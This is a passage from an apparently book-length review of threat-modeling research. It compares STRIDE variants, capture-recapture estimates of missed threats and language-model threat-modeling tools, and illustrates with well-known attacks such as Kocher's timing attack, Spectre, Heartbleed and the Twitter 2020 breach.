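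### Professionals at two automotive companies

In the comparison of STRIDE with eSTRIDE described earlier, Tuma and colleagues scored threats that professionals found in their own companies' systems. One case was at a truck manufacturer, and three of the study's authors worked at Volvo. The teams there analysed an app that drivers and technicians use to update the software in a truck's control units. The other case was at a smaller company that develops autonomous driving, where the teams analysed a platform for testing driving software.

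The truck manufacturer's teams resembled the ones it used in practice. According to an earlier version of the study by Tuma and colleagues, a facilitator kept each team to the procedure, security experts formulated the attacks, and domain experts with about ten years at the company explained how the system worked. The teams had two three-hour sessions, a limit chosen to be realistic. The teams at the autonomous-driving company had no fixed roles and about five hours a day.

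| | Truck manufacturer, STRIDE | Truck manufacturer, eSTRIDE | Autonomous driving, STRIDE | Autonomous driving, eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| High-priority threats among them | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Invalid threats | 15 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Valid threats per hour of team time | 3.0 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The STRIDE teams found fewer high-priority threats than the eSTRIDE teams, but more of medium and low priority. The study had no reference list of threats and did not measure recall, but comparing the teams shows some of what each missed. At the truck manufacturer, the eSTRIDE team found all 4 of the STRIDE team's high-priority threats and 4 more. At the other company, the eSTRIDE team found 11 high-priority threats that the STRIDE team missed, and missed 2 that the STRIDE team found.

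Some of these omissions came from differences of judgement. At the truck manufacturer, six threats appeared only in the STRIDE team's report. The eSTRIDE team had discussed three of them and decided the attacks were not feasible. It missed the other three because it used reduction to skip parts of the diagram.

Starting with the assets did not help the eSTRIDE team find important threats sooner. The truck manufacturer's STRIDE team found most of its high-priority threats on the first day. The eSTRIDE team spent most of the first day adding information about assets to its diagram, and found all but one of its high-priority threats on the second. A team that has to stop after one afternoon might do better with ordinary STRIDE.

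The participants at the two companies also differed in experience. Six of the seven at the truck manufacturer had security training or called themselves experts, while those at the other company were novices. The novices produced about twice as many valid threats an hour, but a smaller share of those threats had high priority. They spent less time than the experts discussing whether an attack was feasible, and these discussions sometimes held the experts up. Most of the novices' invalid threats were duplicates, which a reviewer can remove quickly. The teams analysed different systems, however, so experience may not explain the whole difference. Five of the seven participants at the truck manufacturer had also never been in a threat analysis session, so some of the security experts were new to the task.

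With so few teams, personalities could explain much of the result. Tuma, who had helped develop eSTRIDE, also marked the reports, although she checked doubtful cases with experts from the companies. Most of the 15 invalid threats from the truck manufacturer's STRIDE team were described in too little detail to assess, so the team's low precision may reflect poor note-taking.

### Professionals in New York

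In *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modeling to 25 people at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. The 25 were more than a third of its staff, and none had used a threat modeling method before. The researchers followed what happened after the analysis but did not count missed threats.

Participants used Center of Gravity analysis, a method from military planning, rather than STRIDE or attack trees. Each person states an objective and identifies the one asset on which everything else depends. They then work out what that asset needs, how those needs could fail, who or what could cause the failure, and how to prevent it. After an hour of training, participants spent an average of 37 minutes applying the method to their own jobs.

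Two of the organisation's leaders judged the results. They considered 23 of the 25 threat descriptions accurate and thought 24 of the 25 defence plans would address the threats identified. Their scale was generous, since a rating of "somewhat likely" to be accurate was enough. Only 16 plans had enough detail to carry out immediately. The researchers included one fictitious entry to check that the leaders were paying attention, and the leaders rejected it.

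The plans contained 147 measures. Participants said about a third were new and another third would improve existing defences. The organisation implemented some of them in places it had not previously monitored. Over 120 days, these measures blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and led staff to fix three previously unknown server vulnerabilities.

No student exercise can show real benefits like these. They are evidence that the staff found threats worth acting on, but not of how many they missed. The study also had no comparison group that spent the same time on another method or on discussing weaknesses, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from this procedure.

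### What experts do without a prescribed method

Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024), in *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, watched 12 medical-device security experts at work. Most had at least a decade of experience. Each expert received diagrams of two of three devices (an insulin pump, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer) and spent up to half an hour on each device while thinking aloud. The researchers invented the devices but modelled them on real ones with known vulnerabilities.

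The experts moved around the diagram by several routes rather than working through a list, sometimes following a user through a task. They might begin with a threat, a possible danger to the patient, or a defence they expected the device to need. They also considered how a hospital or a patient might set the device up. This approach would not score well on the first definition of completeness, because an expert who jumps between elements leaves many boxes unconsidered. The study examined how the experts worked but did not measure how much they found, so it cannot establish whether they would do better with a list.

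Thompson and colleagues also describe two earlier studies that did look at results. Shull and colleagues had practitioners and novices each use one of three methods, and found that people using the same method produced very different threat models. Fulton and colleagues had 14 student teams design and build a secure hub for household devices. Teams with more thorough designs and threat models wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities. This is some of the best evidence that completeness matters, although more capable teams may have been better at both planning and coding.

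Recent research still concentrates on practice and opinion. Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Threat modeling is very formal, it’s very technical*, studied how open-source projects do threat modeling and recommended ways to support them. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), practitioners rated three methods for systems that include generative AI. They rated highest a method with tool support and a catalogue of threats specific to such systems, particularly for how well it identified those threats and for the effort it required. They also asked for templates and short training sessions. Such ratings help predict whether people will use a method, but they are weak evidence of how many threats it helps people find, because the students in Scandariato and colleagues' study were comfortable with STRIDE while overlooking most of the listed threats.

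### Whether the student results carry over

Most of the figures come from students, who might do better or worse than professionals. Students don't know the business and can't ask a coworker how a component works. But the students in Scandariato and colleagues' study had more than seven hours of lectures, while Shostack assumed that most practitioners at Microsoft had received no more than two hours of training. The students also had ten days, which few product teams would set aside. Scandariato and colleagues cite research in which students did about as well as professionals at choosing software requirements and estimating delivery times, but neither task requires imagining an attack.

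None of the studies of professionals measured recall, but the automotive results put an upper limit on it. At the truck manufacturer, the STRIDE team found 12 valid threats and the eSTRIDE team found 13, with 6 in common. Together they found 19 different threats, so recall was at most 63% for STRIDE and 68% for eSTRIDE. At the other company, the STRIDE team found 40 and the eSTRIDE team found 32, with 14 in common. That makes 58 different threats, so recall was at most 69% for STRIDE and 55% for eSTRIDE. The true figures are lower if there were threats that both teams missed. Each of these professional teams therefore missed at least three in ten of the valid threats, counting those it considered but rejected as missed.

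The professionals were not clearly faster either. Dividing by team size gives them a rate of 0.6 to 1.9 valid threats per person-hour, including documentation time, compared with 0.9 for the students on the same basis. The systems and marking rules differed, so this shows only that the two groups worked at broadly similar speeds.

Experience seems to affect which threats people find. Tuma and Mbaka (2022) note in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* that experts spread their attention more evenly across the STRIDE categories, while non-experts report many threats of tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. The novices at the autonomous-driving company followed the same pattern as the students and found no elevation-of-privilege threats.

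The student results therefore probably apply best to developers who are new to security. Nobody knows whether experienced specialists' recall is closer to 36% or to the upper limits from the automotive teams.

### Estimating what both teams missed

A company that analyses its own system has no researcher's reference list to check its results against. But if two teams work separately, the company can use the overlap between their results to estimate how many threats remain unfound.

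Suppose two teams analyse the refund desk. One finds 20 valid threats, the other finds 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team's list can serve as a sample of all the threats. The first team found 6 of those 15, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the threats, its 20 threats are 40% of the total, which gives

20 ÷ 0.40 = (20 × 15) ÷ 6 = 50.

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different threats, which is 58% of 50. Neither team found the other 21 or so.

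Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later count how many fish in a second catch have marks. Software engineers adopted it for inspections, in which several people separately look for faults in the same document. Stephen Eick and colleagues at Bell Laboratories used it in 1992 to estimate how many faults were left in software designs before anyone wrote the code.

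For the automotive teams, the formula gives 12 × 13 ÷ 6 = 26 threats at the truck manufacturer, and the teams found 19 of them, or 73%. At the autonomous-driving company, it gives about 91, and the teams found 58, or 63%. These estimates are very rough. When the overlap is as small as 6, one shared threat more or less changes the estimate a lot. In the refund desk example, an overlap of 5 would raise the estimate from 50 to 60, and an overlap of 7 would lower it to about 43. The overlap also depends on someone's judgment about when two differently worded threats are the same.

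The more serious difficulty is that the teams have to be independent, and a shared checklist makes them less so. Suppose the refund desk really has 50 threats, but only 25 are on a checklist that both teams use, and neither team finds anything else. The first team finds 20 of the 25, or 80%, and the second finds 15. If they are independent in every other way, the first team will also have found about 80% of the second team's 15, so 12 threats appear on both lists. The estimate becomes

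(20 × 15) ÷ 12 = 25.

The estimate equals the number of threats on the checklist. The teams have found 23 different threats, which appears to be 92% of the total but is actually 46%. The 25 threats outside the checklist do not affect the estimate because neither team could have found them.

Even without a checklist, both teams will tend to find the obvious threats, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. When Lionel Briand and colleagues evaluated the technique for software inspections in 2000, they found that it could seriously underestimate the number of faults if there were few inspectors. Two teams are therefore a weak basis for a precise estimate.

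The formula can also overestimate the number of threats. If one team looks only at software and the other only at dishonest employees, their lists may have almost no threats in common, and the formula will give an enormous total. The automotive estimates could be too high because the two teams in each company used different methods and one concentrated on the most valuable assets.

Two teams using the same STRIDE tables and threat trees are more likely to underestimate the total number of threats than to overestimate it, so they should treat their estimate as a minimum. If they estimate 50 threats and have found 29, they have good reason to keep looking. If the estimate is barely higher than the number they have found, they may have found most of the threats the checklist covers but missed others outside it.

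## How many threats software and language models find

Much of STRIDE is repetitive, so software can help analysts avoid omissions caused by haste or boredom. Rule-based tools match patterns in a diagram to a fixed library of threats. Language-model tools take the diagram, often with other documents, and generate their own descriptions of threats.

### Matching a diagram to a library

In a rule-based tool such as the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, the analyst draws a data-flow diagram and gives each element a type, such as "web server" or "database". The analyst can also record properties, such as that a flow is encrypted. The program then checks the diagram against a library of rules, each of which pairs a pattern with the text of a threat. The STRIDE-per-element table is easy to turn into such rules.

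One entry might match any flow that crosses a trust boundary from an external entity to a process, and contain the text "An attacker could impersonate [source] to send data to [destination]". At the refund desk, only the customer's request fits this pattern, so the program fills in the names and adds the threat of someone impersonating the customer. The clerk's approval doesn't cross a trust boundary, so this entry would not produce the threat of a thief using a clerk's password.

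The same diagram always gives the same list, so the result is easy to check. But the list can include only threats that somebody has put in the library. The 2025 paper *ThreMoLIA*, which outlines a language-model tool of the same name, argues that existing tools still require manual work and security skills, and that their makers have not adapted them to threats specific to language models.

### Giving the design to a language model

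The tool ThreMoLIA shows how the alternative works:

1. The program stores threat frameworks, including STRIDE and several lists of common weaknesses, in a searchable collection.
2. It gathers the system's diagrams, descriptions and any earlier threat models.
3. It finds the relevant passages and puts them into a prompt along with the design. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.
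4. The language model writes the threats.
5. A quality check, also using a language model, removes threats that appear to be invented.

The extra documents can supply facts that don't fit into a data-flow diagram. If the refund desk's staff handbook allows clerks to approve small claims without a receipt, a language model could connect that rule with the approval flow and suggest that a clerk might split one large false refund into several small ones. A rule-based tool would not read the handbook. The language model may still miss the connection, though, and a second run may produce a different list.

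Some tools do more than list threats. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes one that also generates attack trees, links their steps to a catalogue of known attack techniques and proposes mitigations.

### A test with known vulnerabilities

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of the two kinds of tool. Most earlier evaluations compared a tool's threats with a list written by experts, who may disagree or miss things. This study instead used two applications deliberately built with security flaws. AzureGoat is a web application on Microsoft's cloud, with 7 known vulnerabilities in the scored set. VulnBank is an imitation bank with 63, including 10 in its AI customer support.

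The researchers gave both tools an architecture diagram and a data-flow diagram of each application, and used the list of vulnerabilities only for scoring. ThreMoLIA used OpenAI's GPT-5. The score is a kind of recall, in which an expert counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that would let someone exploit it.

| Application | Tool and material | Vulnerabilities covered | Share |
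|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | Microsoft tool | 4 of 7 | 57.1% |
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA, no extra documentation | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| VulnBank | Microsoft tool | 35 of 63 | 55.6% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 46 of 63 | 73.0% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, some project documentation | 54 of 63 | 85.7% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, more project documentation | 52 of 63 | 82.5% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, the two previous results merged | 58 of 63 | 92.1% |

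Across both applications, the Microsoft tool covered 39 of 70 vulnerabilities (55.7%), and ThreMoLIA's best results add up to 65 of 70 (92.9%).

The Microsoft tool missed all 10 AI flaws, as one would expect if its library has no suitable entries. Those misses account for less than half of the gap between it and ThreMoLIA. Of the other 60 vulnerabilities, the Microsoft tool covered 39 (65%) and ThreMoLIA covered 55 (92%). On AzureGoat, the Microsoft tool missed a flaw that lets one user open another user's records, as the refund desk customer does by changing the ticket number in a web address. It covered every VulnBank flaw in two conventional categories, session management and client-side weaknesses.

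### How far to trust the 93%

The score doesn't penalise a tool for listing irrelevant threats. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat with no matching vulnerability can still be valid, since the number of valid threats has no upper limit, and that ThreMoLIA's quality check had already removed the invented ones. This is reasonable, but a tool that listed every weakness in a textbook would also score well, and someone would have to read the whole list to find the relevant threats. The researchers say they will report precision in a later paper.

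The choice of applications makes this problem worse. A data-flow diagram cannot show whether a programmer forgot to check who owns a ticket, so a tool that reports this weakness from the diagram is guessing from general knowledge of what goes wrong in web applications. Such guesses are usually right when an application was built to contain the common flaws. The warning is still useful to a real team because it gives the testers something to try. I think the result is good evidence that GPT-5 can recall common weaknesses and attach them to a diagram, but much weaker evidence that it can find a flaw peculiar to one company's design.

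There are other reasons for caution:

- Adamov and colleagues developed ThreMoLIA themselves, and they don't say whether the expert who did the marking knew which tool had produced each threat.
- The best VulnBank result combines two configurations, each of which already combined three runs. The Microsoft tool ran once. Repeating it would have changed nothing, since its output doesn't vary, but a user of ThreMoLIA would pay for six runs and have more output to read.
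- The runs with project documentation had information that the Microsoft tool did not. The fairest comparison on VulnBank is the one from the diagram, 46 against 35.
- GPT-5 may have seen both applications, which are public, during training. The researchers renamed them to reduce this risk, but a model could still recognise an unusual combination of parts.

*ACSE-Eval* (2025), which tests whether language models can threat-model cloud infrastructure, raises the same concern, noting that many security tests risk mistaking memorisation for understanding.

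### Comparison with human threat lists

Language models look much worse when their threats are compared with lists that people wrote. In *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (2025), Mollaeefar, Raciti, Van Landuyt and colleagues evaluated 56 threat models that six language-model tools produced for two complex applications with biometric authentication, such as face or fingerprint recognition. They built four baselines, some from novices and some from experts, to represent what human analysts find.

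The generated threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly relative to the baselines, especially at producing expert-level threats. The prompting method affected the results about as much as the underlying model's reasoning ability did, so replacing the model may help no more than rewriting the prompt.

To compare so many lists, Mollaeefar and colleagues used sentence transformers, programs that convert sentences into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. This makes the scoring repeatable, but it can miss threats that match or match threats that differ. "A clerk approves a friend's claim" and "an insider abuses legitimate authority" could describe the same threat, though they have hardly a word in common. "An attacker alters the ticket" and "an attacker alters the approval" are nearly identical sentences, but the attacks need different defences.

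Differences between the tests may explain the gap between this result and ThreMoLIA's 93%. The test on the vulnerable applications mostly covered common weaknesses, and a person decided whether each threat was close enough to count as a match. The biometric benchmark also covered whatever experts had noticed about two unusual systems, and a program did the matching. The studies used different tools as well, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. But the results are consistent with language models being good at recalling general weaknesses and worse at working out what is special about a system.

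In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti criticise tools for "mindlessly repeating common security knowledge". One of their examples comes from a tool called STRIDE-GPT, which listed an instruction to log all successful and failed sign-in attempts as a threat, although it is a countermeasure. They want a description to fit the system, identify the design flaw, explain why the threat matters and propose a mitigation. For the refund desk, "An attacker could tamper with data" does none of this. "Someone with access to the ticket database could raise the amount before the clerk sees it, and the clerk has nothing to compare it with" at least fits the system and identifies the flaw.

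*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports similarly mixed results from a larger collection of 24 system descriptions and 745 known threats. The researchers tried OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet, as a single agent and as two agents working together. The models sped up the work and produced some plausible threats missing from the reference data, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of expert work.

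A model can also get a high mark without finding most of the threats. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) asked five models for threat modeling reports on 26 deliberately vulnerable web projects. GPT-5-mini averaged 29.77 out of 30 for identifying and documenting threats, while Llama 3.1, a much smaller open model, averaged about 14. Full marks required at least five distinct threats, each with details such as its STRIDE category, entry points and mitigation, so a report could get 30 out of 30 and still miss most of what was wrong with the project. The score shows that GPT-5-mini can write a tidy report with the required details, which may make omissions harder to notice.

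### Does specialised training help?

Companies have trained language models further on security or telecommunications texts, which might make them better at threat modeling. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested this on a narrower task than finding threats. They gave each model a description of a threat to a 5G mobile network and asked which STRIDE categories applied.

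The study compared four general-purpose Llama models with four related specialised models, using 52 configurations that varied the prompt and the way the model chose its words. All the models were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each configuration was tested on only six threats, which involved 36 yes-or-no decisions, and the correct answer to 14 of them was "yes".

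The main score was F1, which combines precision and recall, with a deduction for unusable answers. The general-purpose Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored highest, at 68.75%, choosing 11 of the 14 correct labels and 7 wrong ones. Its security-trained relative, Foundation-Sec, scored at most 62.86% when it chose words the same way, with as many correct labels but three more wrong ones. When the researchers let the models choose words with some randomness and combined ten runs, the two models' best scores were equal.

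Someone who ticked all six categories for every threat would have perfect recall and a precision of 14 ÷ 36, or 39%, which gives an F1 of 56%. Only 8 of the 52 configurations scored higher.

Worked examples in the prompt generally helped the larger models. Some of that improvement may come from copying, because one of the four examples and one of the six test threats were both "bidding down" attacks, which force a device to use weaker security.

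Other answers were unusable because some models invented categories, returned code, or described a threat as spoofing and then labelled it tampering. Pourhanifeh and colleagues also report that no model ever expressed uncertainty or declined to answer, though this is less of a fault because the prompt told the models to list only the applicable categories.

The study's scores support its conclusion that nobody should trust these models to do threat modeling on their own. The case for ruling out specialised training is much weaker, because six threats are too few to detect a modest benefit, and some of the "wrong" labels may be defensible since STRIDE's categories overlap.

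Training on the task itself may work better than training on the subject. *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024) reports precision and recall above 0.70 for a version of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained to threat model banking systems. Three other approaches, including STRIDE-GPT and an ordinary chatbot, had precision below 0.6 and recall below 0.30. However, the developers were testing their own system. The scoring also covered mitigations and the codes of the matching security controls in a US government catalogue, so a tool could find the right threat and still score lower for citing the wrong code.

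### Newer models

All of these scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they may understate what the latest ones can do. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack discusses an example of newer output, a sample threat model that accompanied a magazine article about prompts for GPT-5.4. It began with the assets at risk and the likely attackers. He judged it bad, said it was based on dated information, and called it "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it’s fine".

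This is one expert's opinion of one answer, and he objects partly because the answer doesn't begin with his own four questions. His point about credibility matters more, because better writing makes a weak threat model harder to recognise, and a stronger language model will write well whether or not its analysis of the system is sound.

In another post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he warns that small prompt changes that a person would consider meaningless can drastically alter a language model's output. Teams that build threat modeling on such a model therefore need their own tests, which he calls "not a small investment". A team could start with a system it understands well, reword the description several times and see which threats disappear.

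### What to check by hand

A reviewer should first check that everything in the list exists. For example, a language model might report that an attacker could steal sign-in data from the refund desk's cache, a temporary store that is not in the diagram. A simple program can flag this threat because it names an unknown element, but it will miss a threat to the web front end that depends on an imaginary password-reset page. The reviewer should investigate flagged threats before deleting them, because the tool may have identified something missing from the diagram, such as the audit log's reader. The reviewer should also check that the attacks are real, since Siddiq and colleagues found that models invented kinds of attack, such as "Distributed XSS".

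Repeated threats are more of a nuisance than a danger, but there can be many. A rule-based tool may print the same warning for every data flow, and a team that combines several runs of a language model will get the same threat in several wordings. Grouping threats by the element affected, what the attacker does to it and which defence would stop the attack is safer than grouping them by similar wording.

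Assumptions take more effort to find. In an experiment on judging threats, Mbaka and Tuma presented each threat with its description, assumptions, STRIDE category and affected components, and asked participants to justify each threat they accepted as realistic. A team can require the same format from a tool and the same justification from its reviewer. This exposes the assumptions behind the threats on the list, but not those that kept a threat off it, such as a wrong assumption about where the audit log runs. To find those, the reviewer has to compare the list with the 52 pairs and find out why some pairs have no threat listed.

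A language model is a poor substitute for human review, since students with help from GPT-3.5 accepted more fabricated threats than students without it in Mbaka and Tuma's pilot.

The hardest errors to detect are omissions that several runs of one model share. ThreMoLIA's results on VulnBank show how misleading agreement between runs can be. With some documentation it covered 54 vulnerabilities, with more documentation it covered 52, and together the two covered 58. So 54 + 52 − 58 = 48 were in both. The capture–recapture formula then estimates the total as

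(54 × 52) ÷ 48 = 58.5.

VulnBank has 63 known vulnerabilities, and both configurations missed the same five. A team without the answer key would conclude that the tool had found practically everything. More runs of the same model might miss them too. A different model could help, although models trained on much the same text may share some gaps. People who know the business are a better source for the second list, provided they write it before they see the first. At the refund desk, the team would ask the clerks how they would cheat the company before showing them what the software found.

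## Why a list derived from a design stays incomplete

Some threats are missing from the list because the analyst forgot to check something, such as the audit log, and can find them by going back over the diagram. Others can't be found this way, however careful the analyst is, because nothing in the diagram leads to the attack. Well-documented attacks show that these omissions have several causes, and the remedy depends on the cause.

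### Channels that nobody drew

A data-flow diagram shows what data moves from one element to another, but not how long the sender took to produce it. In *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), Paul Kocher showed that this time can reveal a secret key. RSA decryption raises a number to a secret power. A simple program works through the bits of that power one at a time and does an extra multiplication for every 1. The attacker times many decryptions of known messages. For each bit in turn, the attacker calculates how long the extra multiplication would take for each message and checks whether these times explain some of the variation in the measured totals. If they do, the bit is probably 1. In 2003, David Brumley and Dan Boneh used a related attack to extract a web server's private key over a local network.

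One of the refund desk's defences could have a similar weakness. The refund service recomputes each ticket's authentication code and compares it with the attached one. Suppose the code is 32 bytes long and the comparison stops at the first wrong byte. A ticket with the right first byte then takes slightly longer to fail. An insider who can edit tickets and time the rejections can try all 256 values of the first byte, keep the slowest, and move on to the second. This takes at most 256 × 32 = 8,192 guesses, each repeated to average out random delays. Without the timing differences, guessing the whole code would be hopeless. The usual fix is to compare all 32 bytes every time.

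Before 1996, a team would almost certainly not have found this timing attack by studying the diagram for another week. A single checklist item is now enough to find it: does the time an operation takes depend on a secret?

Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, used a channel inside the processor. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions come next and starts on them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. One version of Spectre works like this:

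1. A program checks that a requested position lies inside a table before reading it. The attacker makes many valid requests, so the processor starts to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker requests a position outside the table, at an address that holds a secret.
3. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the secret and uses its value to choose which part of memory to fetch next.
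4. The check fails and the processor discards the result. The attacker then times reads from several parts of memory. The fastest is the one already in the cache, and this reveals the secret.

Meltdown used a similar method to let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory.

A typical data-flow diagram has no symbol for the processor and no arrow between two programs that never exchange data. An analyst could draw a trust boundary between them and conclude that nothing crosses it. Rechecking the diagram wouldn't have helped, because the analyst would have needed a drawing of the shared hardware and would have had to combine two things that specialists already knew. Processors had executed instructions speculatively since the 1990s, and researchers had published cache-timing attacks by 2005.

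### False assumptions and flaws too small to draw

In a Microsoft blog post, *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines*, Michael Howard describes a customer who monitored critical infrastructure through remote devices. Encryption protected the connection against tampering and disclosure. But the system never checked the devices' identities, so an attacker could replace one with a fake that kept reporting normal operation while the infrastructure was under attack. The customer had apparently assumed that an encrypted connection must lead to the right device.

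In this case, more work on the same diagram was enough, and Howard's team found the flaw by applying STRIDE. The element table lists spoofing for both processes and external entities, so it doesn't matter which the analyst calls the device. An assumption does more damage when the analyst uses it to dismiss a pair, as happened with the refund desk's audit log. Only a check against the real system would then reveal the mistake.

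Other flaws are too small to appear in the diagram. Heartbleed, disclosed in April 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used software library for encrypted connections. One side of a connection could check that the other was still there by sending a short message and asking for it back. The request included the message's length, but OpenSSL didn't check that length against the actual message. An attacker could send one byte, claim that it was about 64,000, and receive whatever was stored next to it in the server's memory, possibly including passwords or keys.

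A diagram shows all of this as part of an arrow labelled "encrypted". Even thorough analysis of that arrow would not have exposed a missing length check. Drawing every function is also impractical. One of Howard's customers had modeled a system down to individual function calls, then abandoned threat modeling because it took too long and achieved too little. Finding flaws like Heartbleed requires code review and testing, which is how two separate groups discovered it.

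### Steps that are harmless on their own

The journalist Mat Honan described in *Wired* in 2012 how attackers took over his accounts. They phoned Amazon, gave his name, email address and billing address, and added a new credit card. Then they called again, used the new card's number to prove they were Honan, and added an email address of their own. This let them reset his Amazon password and see the last four digits of his other cards. Apple's support staff accepted those four digits and the billing address as proof of identity and let them into his Apple account. From there they reached his Google and Twitter accounts and erased his phone and laptop.

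Adding a card is normally harmless, and showing a customer the last four digits of a card is good practice. Amazon's analysts could have found the first half of the attack by following what a caller can do after adding a card, but the second half depended on Apple's identity checks, which weren't in Amazon's diagram. Apple's analysts could see those checks but not what Amazon showed its customers. To find the whole attack, each company needed to know how the other used the same four digits.

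Shostack had listed a related difficulty among his open research problems in 2008. Data that a system has checked for one purpose may not be trustworthy for another. He wanted a language in which designers could record what each check was for. Such a record would at least have shown that Amazon displayed the four digits only to help customers recognise their cards.

### Bribed and deceived employees

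In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support workers outside the United States to copy customers' details. The breach affected almost 70,000 people. The criminals wanted to use the details to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. The workers used access the company had given them for their jobs.

A diagram of such a system would include the support worker and the flow of customer data to the worker's screen. The analyst can use the same diagram but must also ask what each person could do with their access. The STRIDE table doesn't prompt that question, but an attack tree may well, as the refund desk's tree does with "bribe the clerk".

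The attack on Twitter in July 2020 relied on employees who meant no harm. According to an investigation by New York State's Department of Financial Services, the attackers phoned staff, claimed to be from the company's IT department and offered to fix a problem with remote access. They directed staff to a copy of the sign-in page and, as an employee typed a password there, entered it on the real page. This sent the employee a request to confirm the sign-in, which some employees approved. The attackers then used Twitter's internal tools to take over the accounts of well-known people and post a bitcoin scam.

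For the refund desk, the pair "clerk, spoofing" would lead an analyst to consider a stolen password, but probably not this attack, because the diagram has no telephone and no IT department. More time might help an analyst who had heard of similar calls. The omission would also distort the attack tree, which puts the cost of obtaining the clerk's second factor at $2,000. A phone call costs almost nothing, so that estimate is reasonable only if the hardware key checks the address of the sign-in page and won't work on a copy.

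### Does "information disclosure" already cover these attacks?

A defender of STRIDE could object that the list already included some of these threats. Kocher's attack, Spectre and Heartbleed all disclose information, and the table lists information disclosure as a threat to every process.

The objection has some force, because a broad entry can lead to a defence that limits the damage from attacks the team has never heard of. For example, a team that writes "information disclosure, refund service" and responds by deleting card details it no longer needs has reduced the damage from all three attacks.

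But a team usually responds to an "information disclosure" entry with a particular defence, chosen for the mechanism it has in mind. The standard defence is encryption or access control. Encryption doesn't stop Kocher's attack, which targets the encryption itself. Access control doesn't stop Spectre, because the processor reads the secret before the program's check takes effect. Testers have the same difficulty, since they can't tell from "information disclosure" that they should measure response times.

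Counting categories as discoveries would also make the score meaningless, because every team that copied out the refund desk's 52 pairs would get credit for finding nearly everything before doing any analysis. A more useful test is whether an entry would have changed what the team built or tested. For these attacks, a bare category would rarely have passed that test.

### Generating every attack from a model

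Formal methods can make a list of threats depend less on the analyst's imagination. In *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (2002), Sheyner and colleagues used model checking, in which software explores every state a system can reach and checks for states that break a stated rule. Model checkers typically report one violation, but they modified theirs to return all of them as an attack graph, in which each path is a sequence of steps that leads to the attacker's goal.

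The example has two computers behind a firewall. An intrusion detection system watches traffic from outside, but not traffic between the two. The researchers supplied four attack steps by hand, each with the conditions it requires and the effects it has. The rule was that an intruder must never gain full control of the second computer, which holds a database, without setting off an alarm. The software found violations such as this one:

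1. Take over the first computer through a flaw in its remote-access program.
2. Use a flaw in file transfer to make the database computer trust the first one.
3. Log in from the first computer to the second without a password.
4. Use a flaw in a local program to gain full control.

Ordinary users do the third step legitimately, so the method is well suited to attacks like the one on Honan, provided somebody has put all the steps into one model.

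The small example had 101 reachable states and took about five seconds. With two more computers and four more attack steps, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 connections. It took two hours to build, of which model checking took five minutes. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* cites this run as evidence that attack graphs "can easily be far too large to be practical".

*Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (Sheyner and Wing, 2004) describes attack graphs as exhaustive, meaning that "no attack is missed". The paper's example shows how much this depends on the model. The intruder has five actions, all based on entries in the CVE list of known vulnerabilities. In a larger version of the example, the software calculates that removing one action, a scan through a badly configured web proxy, would prevent every attack on the target. The administrator could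 block that scan by updating the proxy.

That conclusion follows from the model's rule that an intruder must run a scan before attacking the target's chat program. Intruders usually need a scan to learn that the program is there, but a former employee might already know and could attack it without one. The updated proxy would then make no difference. The software's result is correct for the model, which includes no intruder with that knowledge.

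To keep the graph small, Sheyner and Wing disable an action once the intruder has achieved the action's main purpose. They acknowledge that this excludes attacks that use the action for a side effect. They also warn that an administrator who relies only on an outside vulnerability scanner for the model's data can miss important attacks.

### Generating attacks from the system's checks

The analyst doesn't always have to list the attack steps. *Automated Generation of Attack Trees* (Vigo, Nielson and Nielson, 2014) starts from a description of the system as programs that exchange messages over channels. Each input is a security check, which an attacker passes by gaining the ability to use the input's channel. The software translates the description into rules of the form "an attacker who has these can get that", then works backwards from the attacker's goal.

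They applied this to NemID, then Denmark's national sign-in system. The software took about a second to produce a tree, which simplifies to four ways in:

- the user's ID and PIN, on a phone
- the user's ID, password and one-time password
- a digital certificate
- a login token obtained in any other way

The last entry stands for every attack not foreseen in the description. Vigo and colleagues say an analyst can disregard it by giving it the maximum cost. The entry is the formal counterpart of writing only "information disclosure", since it covers these attacks without identifying any of them.

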